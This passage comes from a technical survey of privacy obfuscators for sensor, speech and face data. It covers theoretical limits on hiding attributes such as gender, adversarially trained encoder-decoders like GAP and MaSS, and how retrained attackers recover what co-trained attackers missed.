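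The limit on accuracy for U rises linearly with the leakage allowed. Let a be the attacker's advantage, defined as the largest difference, over all classifiers, between how often a classifier gives a particular answer in one S group and how often it gives that answer in the other. The attacker's best accuracy on S is then 50% + a/2, and the best accuracy on U is at most 60% + a/2. Each percentage point of accuracy on U above 60% therefore gives the attacker at least one point on S above 50%. If a service needs 95% accuracy on U, an attacker can infer S with at least 85% accuracy. An obfuscator can reach this limit exactly by releasing U itself for a random share of people and the signal from the table for the rest.

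### A general lower bound on error

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* proves a more general result using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D. This is a symmetrical measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it runs from 0 to 1. Here it compares the distribution of U in the two S groups. If Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates for U in those groups, then

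Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √a)²

The result assumes that S and U each have two classes and that the classifier for U sees only the release. The advantage a must be at least as large as that of any possible attacker and no larger than D. Estimating a from one weak attacker would therefore overstate the unavoidable error.

The proof compares one group's true labels with its predictions, those predictions with the other group's predictions, and the other group's predictions with its true labels. If the true labels differ greatly between the groups but the predictions hardly differ, many of the predictions must be wrong.

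In the 90% example, D is about 0.53. With a = 0, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27, which limits accuracy to 86.7%. This bound is correct but much looser than the true limit of 60%. The argument from base rates gives Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ − a, where Δ is the difference between the groups' rates of U = 1. For two-class attributes, that bound is always at least twice as strong.

Both bounds apply to the sum of the two error rates, regardless of group size. Overall accuracy can therefore stay high while a small group has a much higher error rate. If only 1% of people had S = 1 in the example, always predicting U = 0 would be right for 89% of people overall but only 10% of that group.

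The same paper compares nine methods, including two based on differential privacy, on census records and face pictures. The task was to predict income while hiding gender, age or education, or to predict gender while hiding age or ethnicity. No method did well at both prediction and hiding. Those that kept predictions of the useful attribute accurate generally left the private one easier to infer.

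### When the useful label reveals the private one

Speaker identity determines gender, so anyone who can identify the speaker in a released recording and knows that speaker's gender can infer gender from identity. This inference is right whenever the identification is right, and sometimes when it is wrong. Identification therefore cannot be more accurate than the best possible attack on gender. In AudioMNIST, 80% of the speakers are men, so if gender is perfectly hidden, the best attack on gender is 80% accurate and identification can be at most 80% accurate.

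An obfuscator can also reach this cap. AudioMNIST has 48 men and 12 women. Suppose the obfuscator gives each man his own code and assigns each woman four of the men's codes, with no two women sharing a code. For each of a woman's recordings, it picks one of her four codes at random. Each code then comes from a man 80% of the time, which matches the share of men in the dataset, so it reveals nothing about gender. A recipient who always guesses the man with that code identifies all of the men and none of the women.

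The loss looks much smaller when measured in bits. Speaker identity holds 5.91 bits, and this release loses 0.72 of them. This is the minimum loss the entropy limit allows, so the limit is exact here, unlike in the 90% example. But the limit doesn't show that accuracy drops only for the women.

In one test of PASS, Chen and colleagues treated gender as the private attribute and listed accent, age, identity and digit as useful. A retrained attacker identified gender with 79.4% accuracy, and a classifier trained on the released data recognized the speaker 72.7% of the time, down from 98.6% on the original recordings. This drop is consistent with the cap, under which hiding gender perfectly would lose at least about 19 of those 26 points.

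If gender really is hidden, the classifier can't still identify men and women equally well. Whenever its best guess is a woman, that guess has at most a 20% chance of being right. To reach 72.7% accuracy overall, it must have recognized the speaker in at least 88% of the men's recordings and at most 12% of the women's.

Private attributes with more classes can impose a much lower cap. The most common age in AudioMNIST accounts for 16.7% of the recordings, so hiding age perfectly would limit identification accuracy to 16.7%. When Chen and colleagues used PASS to hide gender, accent and age while preserving identity, identification accuracy reached 40.4%, and the retrained attacker predicted age with 41.4% accuracy. The attacker was still about two and a half times as accurate as always guessing the most common age, though Chen and colleagues call the result a "satisfactory compromise".

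The same reasoning can be used to detect a privacy failure without training another attacker. In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues hid gender, accent and age on AudioMNIST. Their co-trained attackers did no better on any of the three than always guessing the most common class, with accuracies of 80.0% for gender and 16.7% for age. Yet a classifier tuned on the released data identified the speaker 83.8% of the time, so looking up that speaker's details would have given the right gender and age at least that often. In another test, with gender as the only private attribute, speaker identification reached about 94.5% accuracy while gender still scored as completely hidden.

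This attack works only on people the attacker already knows something about. A service with user accounts can easily meet that condition, but recognizing a voice doesn't help an attacker who knows nothing about the speaker.

### Gender, age and "user ID" in face pictures

Yang and Ardakanian tested a similar combination of attributes with CLOAK, their diffusion-based obfuscator. They used Adience, a public dataset of face pictures, with "user ID" as the useful attribute and either gender or age as the private one. A frozen task model recognized the user ID in 99.0% of the original pictures.

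When CLOAK hid gender, the task model still recognized the user ID 96.6% of the time, while a raw-data attacker identified gender correctly about 50% of the time. When CLOAK hid age, the task model's accuracy fell to 84.2%. The attacker chose the correct age group out of eight about 33% of the time, compared with 12.5% for uniform guessing.

The meaning of the gender result depends on whether each user ID stands for one person. If it does, the task model can be used to infer gender with at least 96.6% accuracy, so CLOAK has not hidden gender at all. The raw-data attacker would have failed only because it was not suited to the altered pictures.

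Yang and Ardakanian's measurements suggest that user IDs in their data can each cover more than one person, although they describe the data as pictures of "33 subjects". They estimated the mutual information between user ID and gender at only 0.097, presumably in nats. If every ID had a single gender, the true value would equal the entropy of gender, about 0.69 nats when the pictures are evenly divided between men and women. The lower figure is consistent with IDs that each include both men and women, as a photo account with pictures of a whole family would. An error this large would be surprising even for a neural estimate, because both labels have so few classes.

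If the IDs are accounts, the 96.6% means the model can usually identify the account a picture came from. This is compatible with hiding most, though probably not all, of the information about gender. With 0.097 nats of information, an attacker who knew the account could infer gender with an accuracy between about 57% and 72%, compared with 50% for the raw-data attacker.

Yang and Ardakanian attribute the greater loss when hiding age to its closer connection with user ID; they estimated the mutual information between the two at 0.872. This fits the theory, but a comparison of two attributes is weak evidence. Age also has eight classes rather than two, and they set the suppression strength eight times as high for it.

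They also compare CLOAK with the published results for MaSS, which kept accuracy for user ID at 72.6% when hiding gender and 50.1% when hiding age. Those results used a version of Adience with 1,042 IDs rather than 33, which made recognizing the right ID much harder, so the gap of 24 to 34 points is weak evidence of which obfuscator preserves more.

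## Removing the attribute with encoder-decoders trained against an attacker

The limits on usefulness apply to every obfuscator, however it is built. For about a decade, a common way to build one has been to train two neural networks against each other: an obfuscator that alters the records, and an attacker that tries to infer the private attribute from the altered records. Newer obfuscators such as PrivDiffuser and PASS work differently, but their designers still compare them with obfuscators trained this way.

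### One training round

Suppose a designer wants to hide gender in motion recordings while keeping activity recognizable. The designer needs original recordings labeled with both gender and activity, and feeds them to the networks in small random batches. The encoder and decoder together form the obfuscator, which turns each recording into a released record of the same size. Many designs also feed random numbers into the obfuscator, so the same recording can produce a different output each time.

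The attacker then estimates the probability that each released record in this batch came from a woman. Its error is the cross-entropy, which is −log p averaged over the batch, where p is the probability it gave to the true class. The training software adjusts the attacker slightly to reduce this error and leaves the obfuscator unchanged.

Next, the software holds the attacker fixed and calculates how a small change to each number in the released records would affect the attacker's error. It traces these effects back through the decoder and encoder, then adjusts both to raise the error. If the attacker relies on how hard each foot lands, the obfuscator learns to disguise that. In later rounds the attacker may start using another clue, such as the timing of the steps, which the obfuscator must then disguise too. Training repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

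An obfuscator with no other goal could win by releasing the same record for everyone. One way to prevent this is to add a task loss. A third network learns to recognize activity from the released records, and the obfuscator is penalized for that network's errors. If g is the obfuscator, h the attacker and u the activity classifier, with average errors L_S for gender and L_U for activity, the objective is

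min over g and u, max over h: λ L_U(u, g) − L_S(h, g)

In this minimax objective, the attacker chooses h to maximize the expression by minimizing its own error, while the obfuscator and the activity classifier minimize the expression. The weight λ sets the importance of classifying activity relative to hiding gender.

The other way is to set a distortion budget D, which needs no activity labels:

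min over g, max over h: −L_S(h, g), with the average of d(X', X) at most D

Here d measures how far a released record is from its original, usually by the squared differences between their numbers.

### Censored representations

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied this kind of training to private attributes. They trace the idea of training against a predictor to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, in which a network learned features that could not be predicted from one another. Their loss was a weighted combination of the error in rebuilding the original record, the attacker's success and the error on the useful task.

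Their main concern was fairness. On US census records, they hid gender while predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. On hospital records, they hid whether a patient was white while predicting readmission. In both cases the encoder's feature vector replaced the original record. They measured success by the gap between the two groups in how often the final classifier predicted a high income or a readmission. A small gap is desirable for fairness, but it is weak evidence of privacy, because a classifier trained to predict income may ignore traces of gender that an attacker would use.

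A second experiment released pictures instead of features. Edwards and Storkey printed surnames at random positions on half of their training photographs of faces, and the attacker had to tell whether a picture contained text. The training data never included the same photograph both with and without a surname. The obfuscator learned to paint over the letters plausibly, although zooming in revealed flaws. A printed name occupies one small region, so removing it was much easier than hiding gender, which they left for later work.

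### A distortion budget instead of task labels

A task loss keeps data useful only for the tasks the designer anticipated. *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a limit, D, on the average distortion, so that a data holder could publish records without knowing how recipients would use them. In this approach, called generative adversarial privacy (GAP), the obfuscator's loss includes a penalty whenever the average distortion exceeds D, and the penalty becomes more severe as training continues. The attacker trains for several passes through the data for each pass by the obfuscator, which helps it keep up with the obfuscator's changes.

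They also showed that if the attacker is always the best possible one and its error is measured by cross-entropy, the obfuscator minimizes I(X'; S) within the distortion budget, which is the problem Calmon and Fawaz posed in 2012. If the error is instead the attacker's share of wrong guesses, the obfuscator minimizes the accuracy of the best possible guess.

Huang and colleagues first checked how close training comes to this ideal using artificial data simple enough that they could compute the best answer. In one test, each record was a single bit that matched the private bit 75% of the time, and both values of each bit were equally common. The attacker in the evaluation knew these probabilities and how the obfuscator worked, like the analyst Calmon and Fawaz describe.

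Suppose 100 people have a private bit of 1, and 75 of them have a record of 1. Another 100 people have a private bit of 0, and 25 of them have a record of 1. An obfuscator that can see both the private bit and the record can change 25 of the ones in the first group to zeros and 25 of the zeros in the second group to ones. This changes only a quarter of the records and leaves half of each group with a released bit of 1, so the attacker can guess the private bit with at most 50% accuracy.

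An obfuscator that sees only the record must treat the two groups alike. Huang and colleagues prove that if it changes a share D of the records, the attacker's accuracy is at least 75% minus half of D, for D up to 50%. Lowering the accuracy to 50% therefore requires changing half the records, and the released bit then contains no information about the original one. If the obfuscator can change at most 20% of the records, the attacker is right 65% of the time, compared with 55% when the obfuscator also sees the private attribute. That second obfuscator needs the person's true private attribute every time it releases a record, which is reasonable on the user's own phone but less so elsewhere.

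Obfuscators trained on 10,000 such examples came within about three percentage points of the best possible result. In *Learning Generative Adversarial RePresentations (GAP) under Fairness and Censoring Constraints* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2019), an obfuscator came within about 0.7 points on records of 32 numbers whose averages differed between the two private groups. This obfuscator could only add random noise and shift the numbers, so it mainly had to learn where to add the noise.

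The solution shows why targeted noise can hide the attribute better than the same amount spread evenly. Suppose a record has two measurements, each with a natural variance of 1, and the group averages are four units apart on the first and one unit apart on the second. If the total noise variance can be at most 1, the best obfuscator adds all of it to the first measurement. With groups of equal size, this lowers the best attacker's accuracy from 98.0% to 93.3%, while dividing the noise equally lowers it only to 95.4%. The attacker is still very accurate because the permitted noise is small compared with the difference between the groups.

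### GAP on photographs and census records

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for real data, so the strongest attacker can't be used for comparison. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Privacy*, tested GAP on 1,940 grey-scale photographs of faces from the GENKI collection, with gender as the private attribute. They compared two obfuscators. One combined a little random noise with the whole picture in a five-layer network. The other generated a pattern from random noise and added that pattern to the picture.

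The co-trained attacker, a seven-layer image classifier, became steadily less accurate as the allowed distortion grew. At the same distortion, the first obfuscator hid gender better than the second. Both mostly altered the eyes, nose, mouth, beard and hair, where people also look for signs of gender. Huang and colleagues did not report how useful the altered pictures were for any other purpose.

Liao and colleagues did measure usefulness. On the census records, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 85% to 66%, which was the share of men in the test data, while accuracy in predicting high incomes fell from 84.5% to 82%. Roughly three quarters of the people in these records earn $50,000 or less, so always guessing "low" would be right about 75% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the release lost about a quarter of the original data's advantage in predicting income.

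The family relationship column can reveal gender, since someone recorded as a "husband" is a man. Hiding gender and relationship together lowered income accuracy by up to another three points at the same level of gender accuracy.

On about 20,000 colour photographs from another collection, UTKFace, the accuracy of gender classification fell from 94% to 62%. Always guessing "man" would have been right 54.6% of the time, so the photographs still carried some information about gender. A classifier could still identify a person's ethnicity, out of four groups, with more than 74% accuracy, about 14% below its accuracy on the originals. The average error in estimating age rose from 7.2 to 8.7 years. The obfuscator had trained without ethnicity or age labels, so these results support the claim that a distortion budget keeps data useful for more than one task. The gender figures are best treated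 as results against an attacker trained alongside the obfuscator.

### Blocking reconstruction as well

A phone app may send features instead of pictures because features look meaningless to people. But an attacker who can run the app on their own photographs can train a decoder to turn features back into faces. In *DeepObfuscator*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder to prevent both this reconstruction and the inference of private attributes.

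They first showed that training an encoder to prevent attribute inference gives little protection against reconstruction, and vice versa. When the encoder was trained only to prevent attribute inference, the rebuilt photographs were clear enough to recognize the person. When it was trained only to prevent reconstruction, the rebuilt photographs looked like almost nothing, but a classifier still identified gender from them with 93.7% accuracy. The second result suggests that looking at the photographs is not a reliable way to judge privacy.

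DeepObfuscator has four networks: the encoder, a task classifier, an attacker that infers the private attribute and an attacker that rebuilds the picture. Training repeats a cycle of four batches:

1. The encoder changes so that the rebuilt picture looks less like the original and more like random noise, while the task remains possible.
2. The encoder changes to increase the error of the attribute attacker, again with the task loss as a counterweight.
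3. Both attackers learn from the current features.
4. The task classifier learns from the current features.

Li and colleagues tested the system on CelebA with smiling as the useful attribute and gender as the private one. Accuracy for gender fell from 97.36% to 58.85%, while accuracy for smiling fell by about two points, to 91.53%. Women appear in about 58% of CelebA pictures, so the attacker did about as well as it would have by always predicting "woman". The similarity between original and rebuilt pictures, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.95 to 0.32. Forty volunteers, after seeing a rebuilt picture, picked the right person from four photographs 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

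Li and colleagues trained three new reconstruction networks with different designs on the finished encoder's output, and none did better than the co-trained one. They report gender results only for the co-trained attacker, so the evidence that the encoder resists reconstruction is stronger than the evidence that it resists attribute inference.

Their other results again show that a private attribute is harder to hide when it correlates with the attributes being preserved. When the encoder had to preserve "high cheekbones" as well as smiling, accuracy at predicting gender rose from 58.85% to 63.96%. In a test on pictures of 26 drivers, the system recognized what the driver was doing with 95.49% accuracy, but the attacker still identified the driver 30.38% of the time. That is much lower than the 99.97% for unprotected features but about eight times the rate for random guessing.

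### Sensor data that existing apps can read

DeepObfuscator outputs a large block of features, so the cloud service has to use the classifier that was trained with the encoder. *Olympus* (Raval, Machanavajjhala and Pan, 2019) obfuscates phone sensor data but releases records in their original format. It uses an app's existing classifier as a frozen task model during training. The obfuscator learns to produce records that this classifier can classify, so the app's developer does not have to change anything. The training does not specifically preserve information that the classifier doesn't use.

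*ObscureNet* (2021), by Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei, also releases sensor data in the original format, but its attacker reads the feature vector inside the obfuscator. The encoder learns to remove gender from this vector, and the decoder rebuilds the recording from the vector and a separate gender input. At release time, the obfuscator can give the decoder a false gender or one chosen at random. If the encoder leaves traces of the true gender in the feature vector, they can pass into the released recording along with the substitute.

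### Several attributes, and features that nobody listed

By 2024, designers could hide attributes in sensor data or photographs, but they had mostly relied on squared differences to preserve attributes they had not listed. In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues combined these aims in one training objective. It uses a separate attacker for each private attribute, a separate classifier for each useful attribute, and a further loss meant to preserve unlisted attributes.

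For each private attribute, the loss penalizes the obfuscator only while the attacker's cross-entropy is below H(S) − m, where H(S) is the attribute's entropy and m is the permitted leak. With m = 0, the penalty disappears once the attacker's error is as high as it would be if it predicted from class frequencies alone. For each useful attribute, the penalty disappears once the classifier's error is low enough.

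The loss for unlisted attributes, called InfoNCE, is lower when a network can match an original record to its release. The network receives features of one original record and a batch of released records, and picks the release that came from that original. It can do this reliably only if the releases retain enough detail to distinguish one record from another, so the obfuscator is trained to keep that detail.

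This test has an advantage over squared differences, which compare each number only with the number in the same position. If an obfuscator delayed a whole recording by a fraction of a second, almost every number would change, although a recipient could still recognize the activity. A matching network can learn to ignore the delay. But the test can measure only a limited amount of information. Picking one release out of 128 takes seven bits, so a batch of 128 gives no reward for preserving more.

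Chen and colleagues tested the choice on MotionSense by hiding gender and identity while leaving activity unlisted. They tuned an activity classifier on the released data and used co-trained attackers to predict gender and identity.

| Obfuscator | NAG for gender | NAG for identity | NAG for activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaSS | 0.0% | 0.3% | 89.8% |
| MaSS with squared differences | 0.9% | 2.6% | 81.6% |
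| MaSS with no loss for unlisted attributes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| GAP | 0.5% | 3.1% | 83.8% |

The matching loss kept more of the activity signal than squared differences did, but much of that signal remained even without a loss to protect it. The private scores are all close to zero, but only against attackers trained alongside the encoder-decoders.

The approach also worked on speech. When MaSS hid gender, accent, age and identity in AudioMNIST, a tuned classifier still recognized the spoken digit with 96.8% accuracy, even though the digit was not listed as an attribute to preserve. The attacker trained alongside MaSS identified the speaker 1.95% of the time, compared with 1.67% for guessing among 60 people. The digit is easy to separate from the hidden attributes because every speaker said every digit.

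Face pictures were harder for MaSS. When it hid gender in Adience, accuracy at predicting age group, an unlisted attribute, fell from 93.2% to 76.6%. GAP reached 60.5% in the same test. The obfuscator from Malekzadeh and colleagues preserved age slightly better than MaSS, at 79.9%, but its attacker identified gender 66.5% of the time. The attacker trained alongside MaSS identified gender 52.4% of the time, which matches the majority baseline, but a retrained attacker reached 60.3%.

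The designer can hide an attribute only partly by raising its allowance m. On AudioMNIST, Chen and colleagues kept the allowances for gender, accent and age at zero and raised the one for identity from 0 to 1.46 nats. Speaker identification accuracy rose steadily from 1.8% to 26.0%, while the age attacker's accuracy stayed at 16.7%, no better than guessing. Identifying a known speaker also reveals their age, so the co-trained age attacker again missed some of the leak.

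### Making the attacker wrong or making it uncertain

Most of these systems train the obfuscator to increase the attacker's error. Roy and Boddeti proposed increasing the attacker's uncertainty instead. The two goals seem similar while the attacker predicts the attribute well, but they have different optima.

Suppose the private attribute is gender and the attacker gives the true class a probability p. The obfuscator can be trained to make the attacker wrong, by minimizing the loss log p, or to make it uncertain, by minimizing the negative entropy of its prediction.

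| Attacker's probability for the true class | Loss for making it wrong | Loss for making it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.33 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.06 |

Both losses initially lower the probability that the attacker assigns to the true gender from 90%. The second loss is lowest at 50%, so if the probability overshoots to 10%, training moves it back up. The first loss continues to fall below 50%, so a released record scores much better if the attacker assigns 99% probability to the wrong gender than if it assigns 50% to each.

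The two losses also differ in how strongly they push the obfuscator. Measured on the attacker's log-odds, the quantity that a two-class network normally computes before converting it to a probability, the push from the first loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability the attacker gives the true class. This push is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.9 when p is 10%, so it is weakest when gender is most exposed and strongest when the obfuscator has already gone too far. The second loss pushes with a strength of about 0.2 at both 90% and 10%, in opposite directions, and not at all at 50%.

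In theory the first loss need not cause a lasting problem. An attacker that is mostly wrong will learn to reverse its answers in the next few rounds, and the obfuscator will have to change in response. If the attacker always adapted fully, the released records would end up containing no information about gender. In practice the two networks can keep changing in response to each other, and the designer may stop training before the attacker has adapted to the obfuscator's latest change.

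As Liao and colleagues raised the distortion budget on UTKFace photographs, the obfuscator first smoothed out details such as lip colour, then made some faces look like the opposite gender, and finally blurred many faces too much to be useful. The changed faces completely hide gender, as they claim, only if the released faces that look like men come from men and women in the same proportions as in the whole collection.

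*InfoScrub* (Wang, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) uses an encoder-decoder that can move a photograph from one class towards another, for example from a face without glasses towards one with them. It then searches for an intermediate picture that leaves a classifier as uncertain as possible about the attribute but still resembles the original.

Training the encoder to maximize the attacker's uncertainty is better than training it to maximize the attacker's error when the classes are equally common. When they are not, maximizing uncertainty still pushes the attacker's prediction towards 50/50, although an attacker that has learned nothing from the released data should predict the class frequencies.

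The limit in *MaSS* is a compromise between the two. The obfuscator is rewarded for increasing the attacker's error, but only until the average error reaches H(S), which accounts for unequal classes. Because the limit applies to an average, individual records can remain exposed. With two equal classes, the attacker could assign the true gender a probability of 90% for half of the records and about 28% for the rest, and the average error would equal the limit.

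### What training costs

The networks are hard to keep in balance. Edwards and Storkey explain that an attacker that is too good gives the obfuscator only a weak signal to learn from, as the 1 − p above would suggest, while a poor one gives it a misleading signal. They tried pausing the attacker's training when its accuracy exceeded 90% and the obfuscator's when it fell below 60%, but this helped only sometimes. For each of their two fairness datasets, they trained 100 versions with different settings on each of five random splits of the data, for a total of 1,000 training runs.

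Later designs try to reduce the problem. Li and colleagues train the task classifier and both attackers before adversarial training begins, and Chen and colleagues also start from networks trained on the original data. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) dampens the interaction between the networks to make it more stable. It also builds the encoder in stages, so the encoder grows during training, which is a drawback on a phone. The same paper suggests training against a series of increasingly capable attackers. This would probably make the result more reliable, but it requires more training.

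The designer also needs the private label of every person in the training data, though these people need not be the obfuscator's users. Li and colleagues trained DeepObfuscator on CelebA and applied it to a different set of faces, where the attacker's gender accuracy was 53.74%, compared with 57.23% when they trained it on that second set. Gender labels are easy to get because large public collections include them. For an attribute such as an illness or a political opinion, someone may first have to assemble the kind of dataset that the obfuscator is supposed to make unnecessary.

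Most of these obfuscators are also specific to one choice of private and useful attributes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DeepObfuscator has to be retrained from scratch when the useful task changes. Changing the private attribute has the same effect because it requires a different attacker. Training also fixes the balance between hiding and usefulness. Raising the weight on hiding gender from 1 to 10 reduced the attacker's accuracy from 58.85% to 55.85% and accuracy for smiling from 91.53% to 89.52%, but a user would need both trained versions to switch between these settings.

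The number of versions grows quickly. There are seven ways to hide one or more of gender, age and weight group, and offering four strengths for each would require 28 trained obfuscators. Training an obfuscator takes much more computation than running it. DeepObfuscator takes up 5.6 megabytes and processes a picture on a Google Pixel 3 in about a tenth of a second. Chen and colleagues trained MaSS for 200 passes through the data on MotionSense, 2,000 on AudioMNIST and 4,000 on the face pictures in Adience, for each set of attributes and allowances they tried.

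## What an attacker recovers after retraining or pooling records

Most of the low scores for adversarially trained obfuscators come from the attacker that each obfuscator trained against. Anyone who concludes from such a score that gender is hidden is relying on three claims:

1. The co-trained attacker does no better on released records than someone who guesses.
2. No other attacker would do better on the same records.
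3. If one record reveals little about gender, many records from the same person also reveal little.

The published scores measure only how well the private attribute is hidden from the attacker trained alongside the hiding method. A new classifier trained on the released records often recovers much of what that attacker missed, and small leaks can add up when an attacker holds many records from one person.

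### Why the designer's estimate is a lower bound

The second claim fails because a classifier's estimate of the leak is only a lower bound, as Chen and colleagues prove in *PASS*. The estimate is H(S) minus the classifier's cross-entropy, so every flaw in the co-trained attacker's predictions lowers the estimate.

Suppose men and women are equally common, and for each released record the best possible attacker assigns 90% probability to one gender and is right 90% of the time. The true leak is then 0.53 bits per record. The designer's estimate of the leak depends on the probability that the co-trained attacker assigns to the same gender.

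| Co-trained attacker's probability | Cross-entropy | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 3.00 bits | −2.00 bits |

The released records contain the same information in all three rows. An obfuscator can therefore reduce the estimate to zero by confusing its attacker, and the MaSS training loss would then stop penalizing it.

Apart from sampling error, a high estimate proves that there is a leak, but there can also be a leak when the estimate is low. The leak cannot exceed H(S), which is at most one bit for a two-class attribute. Chen and colleagues describe the leak that remains as "unknown and potentially unbounded", but only the shortfall in the estimate can grow without limit.

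### Overlearning and de-censoring

By 2019, there was evidence that retraining could defeat adversarial removal. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) studied systems in which a phone runs the first part of a neural network and sends the resulting features to a server, which finishes the task. They found that a network trained for one simple task also learns to recognize attributes that have little to do with it, and they called this overlearning. For example, features from a network trained to classify gender in photographs also revealed race, although gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data.

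Censoring tries to remove the private attribute by training the encoder against an attacker. In a test of this method, a new attacker had its own labelled records, half as many as the training set contained. It passed them through the finished encoder and trained on the resulting features. It had the same architecture as the attacker used to train the encoder, so it had no advantage in size.

| Dataset | Task | Private attribute | Majority baseline | Uncensored features | Censored features | After de-censoring |
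|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Places365 | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Twitter | Age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

The last four columns give the attacker's accuracy for the private attribute. Censoring lowered it noticeably for race and type of scene, but even there the attacker did much better than the majority baseline. On Twitter, censoring reduced accuracy for the private attribute, the author, by about four points and accuracy for the useful attribute, age, by 18. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier study of censoring did. They point out that the earlier study tested its features with logistic regression, a simpler classifier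 than the network it had trained against.

Stronger censoring did not stop attackers from inferring the private attribute. When Song and Shmatikov gave the adversarial loss more weight on FaceScrub and Twitter, performance on the intended task fell, while the attacker's accuracy on the private attribute fell slightly or stayed the same. On UTKFace and Yelp, the added weight made the private attribute easier to infer. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the co-trained attacker may have dominated the training.

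They also tested a second kind of censoring, which limits how much information the features hold about both the whole record and the private attribute. This reduced identification on FaceScrub to 10.6%, but it hurt performance on the task more than adversarial training did on almost every dataset.

The de-censoring step takes the attack further:

1. The attacker trains a separate network on original records to predict the private attribute, and keeps the features that this network computes.
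2. A small network learns to convert the censored features of each record into something close to those uncensored features.
3. A classifier learns to predict the private attribute from the converted features.

Converting the features recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that censoring had removed on UTKFace. On FaceScrub, accuracy was higher than with the uncensored features. Conversion cannot add information about the person in the record, so the earlier attackers must have missed some of the information already there. A retrained attacker's score is therefore only a lower bound on what can be recovered, and one retrained classifier's failure is limited evidence of privacy.

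Some leaks would have remained even if more private attributes had been listed. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so an attacker model trained for censoring would have had no racial differences to learn from. Features from these classifiers still revealed the race of new faces with about 61% to 62% accuracy, nearly the same as when the training data included all races.

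Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning may be intrinsic, because there may be no set of features that reveals gender accurately without also revealing race or identity. The data doesn't impose this limit for race, since releasing only the word "man" or "woman" for each UTKFace image would reveal gender and almost nothing about race. Their experiments are better evidence that training a network for one task, even with censoring, doesn't reliably produce such a limited release.

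### Six obfuscators and a retrained attacker

Song and Shmatikov attacked feature vectors from small networks. In *PASS*, Chen and colleagues tested whether newer obfuscators that return data in the original format had the same weakness. They trained six of these obfuscators on MotionSense to hide gender and identity while preserving activity. They then compared each obfuscator's co-trained attacker with a medium-sized classifier trained on the finished obfuscator's output. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

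| Obfuscator | Gender, co-trained | Gender, retrained | Identity, co-trained | Identity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR | 62.8% | 82.8% | 11.7% | 37.5% |
| GAP | 57.0% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 48.1% |
| MSDA | 57.0% | 83.8% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| BDQ | 64.5% | 79.9% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| PPDAR | 56.9% | 83.9% | 6.1% | 48.3% |
| MaSS | 57.5% | 83.7% | 6.4% | 48.4% |
| Majority baseline | 57.0% | 57.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
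| Original data | 98.0% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

MSDA is the obfuscator from Malekzadeh and colleagues, and PPDAR is the one from Wu, Wang and colleagues.

The accuracy for MaSS gives a minimum leak in bits. A classifier that is wrong about gender 16.3% of the time leaves at most 0.64 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of an event with that probability. The uncertainty beforehand was 0.99 bits, so each released window must contain at least 0.34 bits about gender. The same calculation with the co-trained attacker's accuracy gives a minimum of 0.002 bits.

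The scores against the co-trained attackers were not useful even for ranking the obfuscators. BDQ and ALR did worst against their own attackers but best against the retrained ones, although their results varied a lot between training runs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found a similar pattern for attacks that reconstruct training images. Adapting the attack exposed the most additional leakage in the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

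Chen and colleagues then trained the obfuscators on only half of the data, while the attacker kept all of it. The retrained attacker's accuracy in predicting gender rose for five of the six obfuscators, reaching 84.9% for MaSS. This is a realistic concern, since a large service may well have more labelled recordings than the obfuscator's designer.

The results were even worse on photographs and audio. On CelebA photographs, a retrained attacker's NAG for gender was above 90% for every obfuscator except GAP, for which it was 83%. On MotionSense, it was at most 66%. When MaSS hid gender in AudioMNIST, the retrained attacker was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% on the original recordings. MaSS's designers had reported a NAG of zero for gender in similar tests with the co-trained attacker.

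Chen and colleagues were promoting PASS, which doesn't train against an attacker, so they had a reason to look for this weakness. But several of them had also developed MaSS. The main limitation of the MotionSense experiment is that the same 24 people appear in the training and test data. The retrained attacker identified the person in up to 48% of the windows, which would also have helped it infer gender. Its accuracy would probably be lower for people it wasn't trained on, as it is on the original recordings.

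### Two conflicting scores for MaSS

Yang and Ardakanian also tested MaSS on MotionSense, to compare it with CLOAK, and their result looks much better for privacy than the one in *PASS*. Their attacker's accuracy in predicting gender differed from 50% by 6.88 percentage points, compared with 43.52 points on the original data. In *PASS*, the retrained attacker's accuracy was almost 34 points above 50%.

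The main difference is that Yang and Ardakanian used a raw-data attacker. If men account for about 57% of the windows in their data, as they do in Chen and colleagues' version, the accuracy of an attacker who always answers "man" would be about seven points from 50%. The score of 6.88 is therefore about what to expect from a classifier that learned nothing from the released data.

An attacker trained on raw data may learn nothing about gender from MaSS's output either because the gender information is gone or because the attacker's classifier doesn't work on the altered data. The second explanation is more likely, because frozen task models also failed to recognize activity in MaSS's output while fine-tuned ones succeeded, and the retrained attacker in *PASS* could still infer gender.

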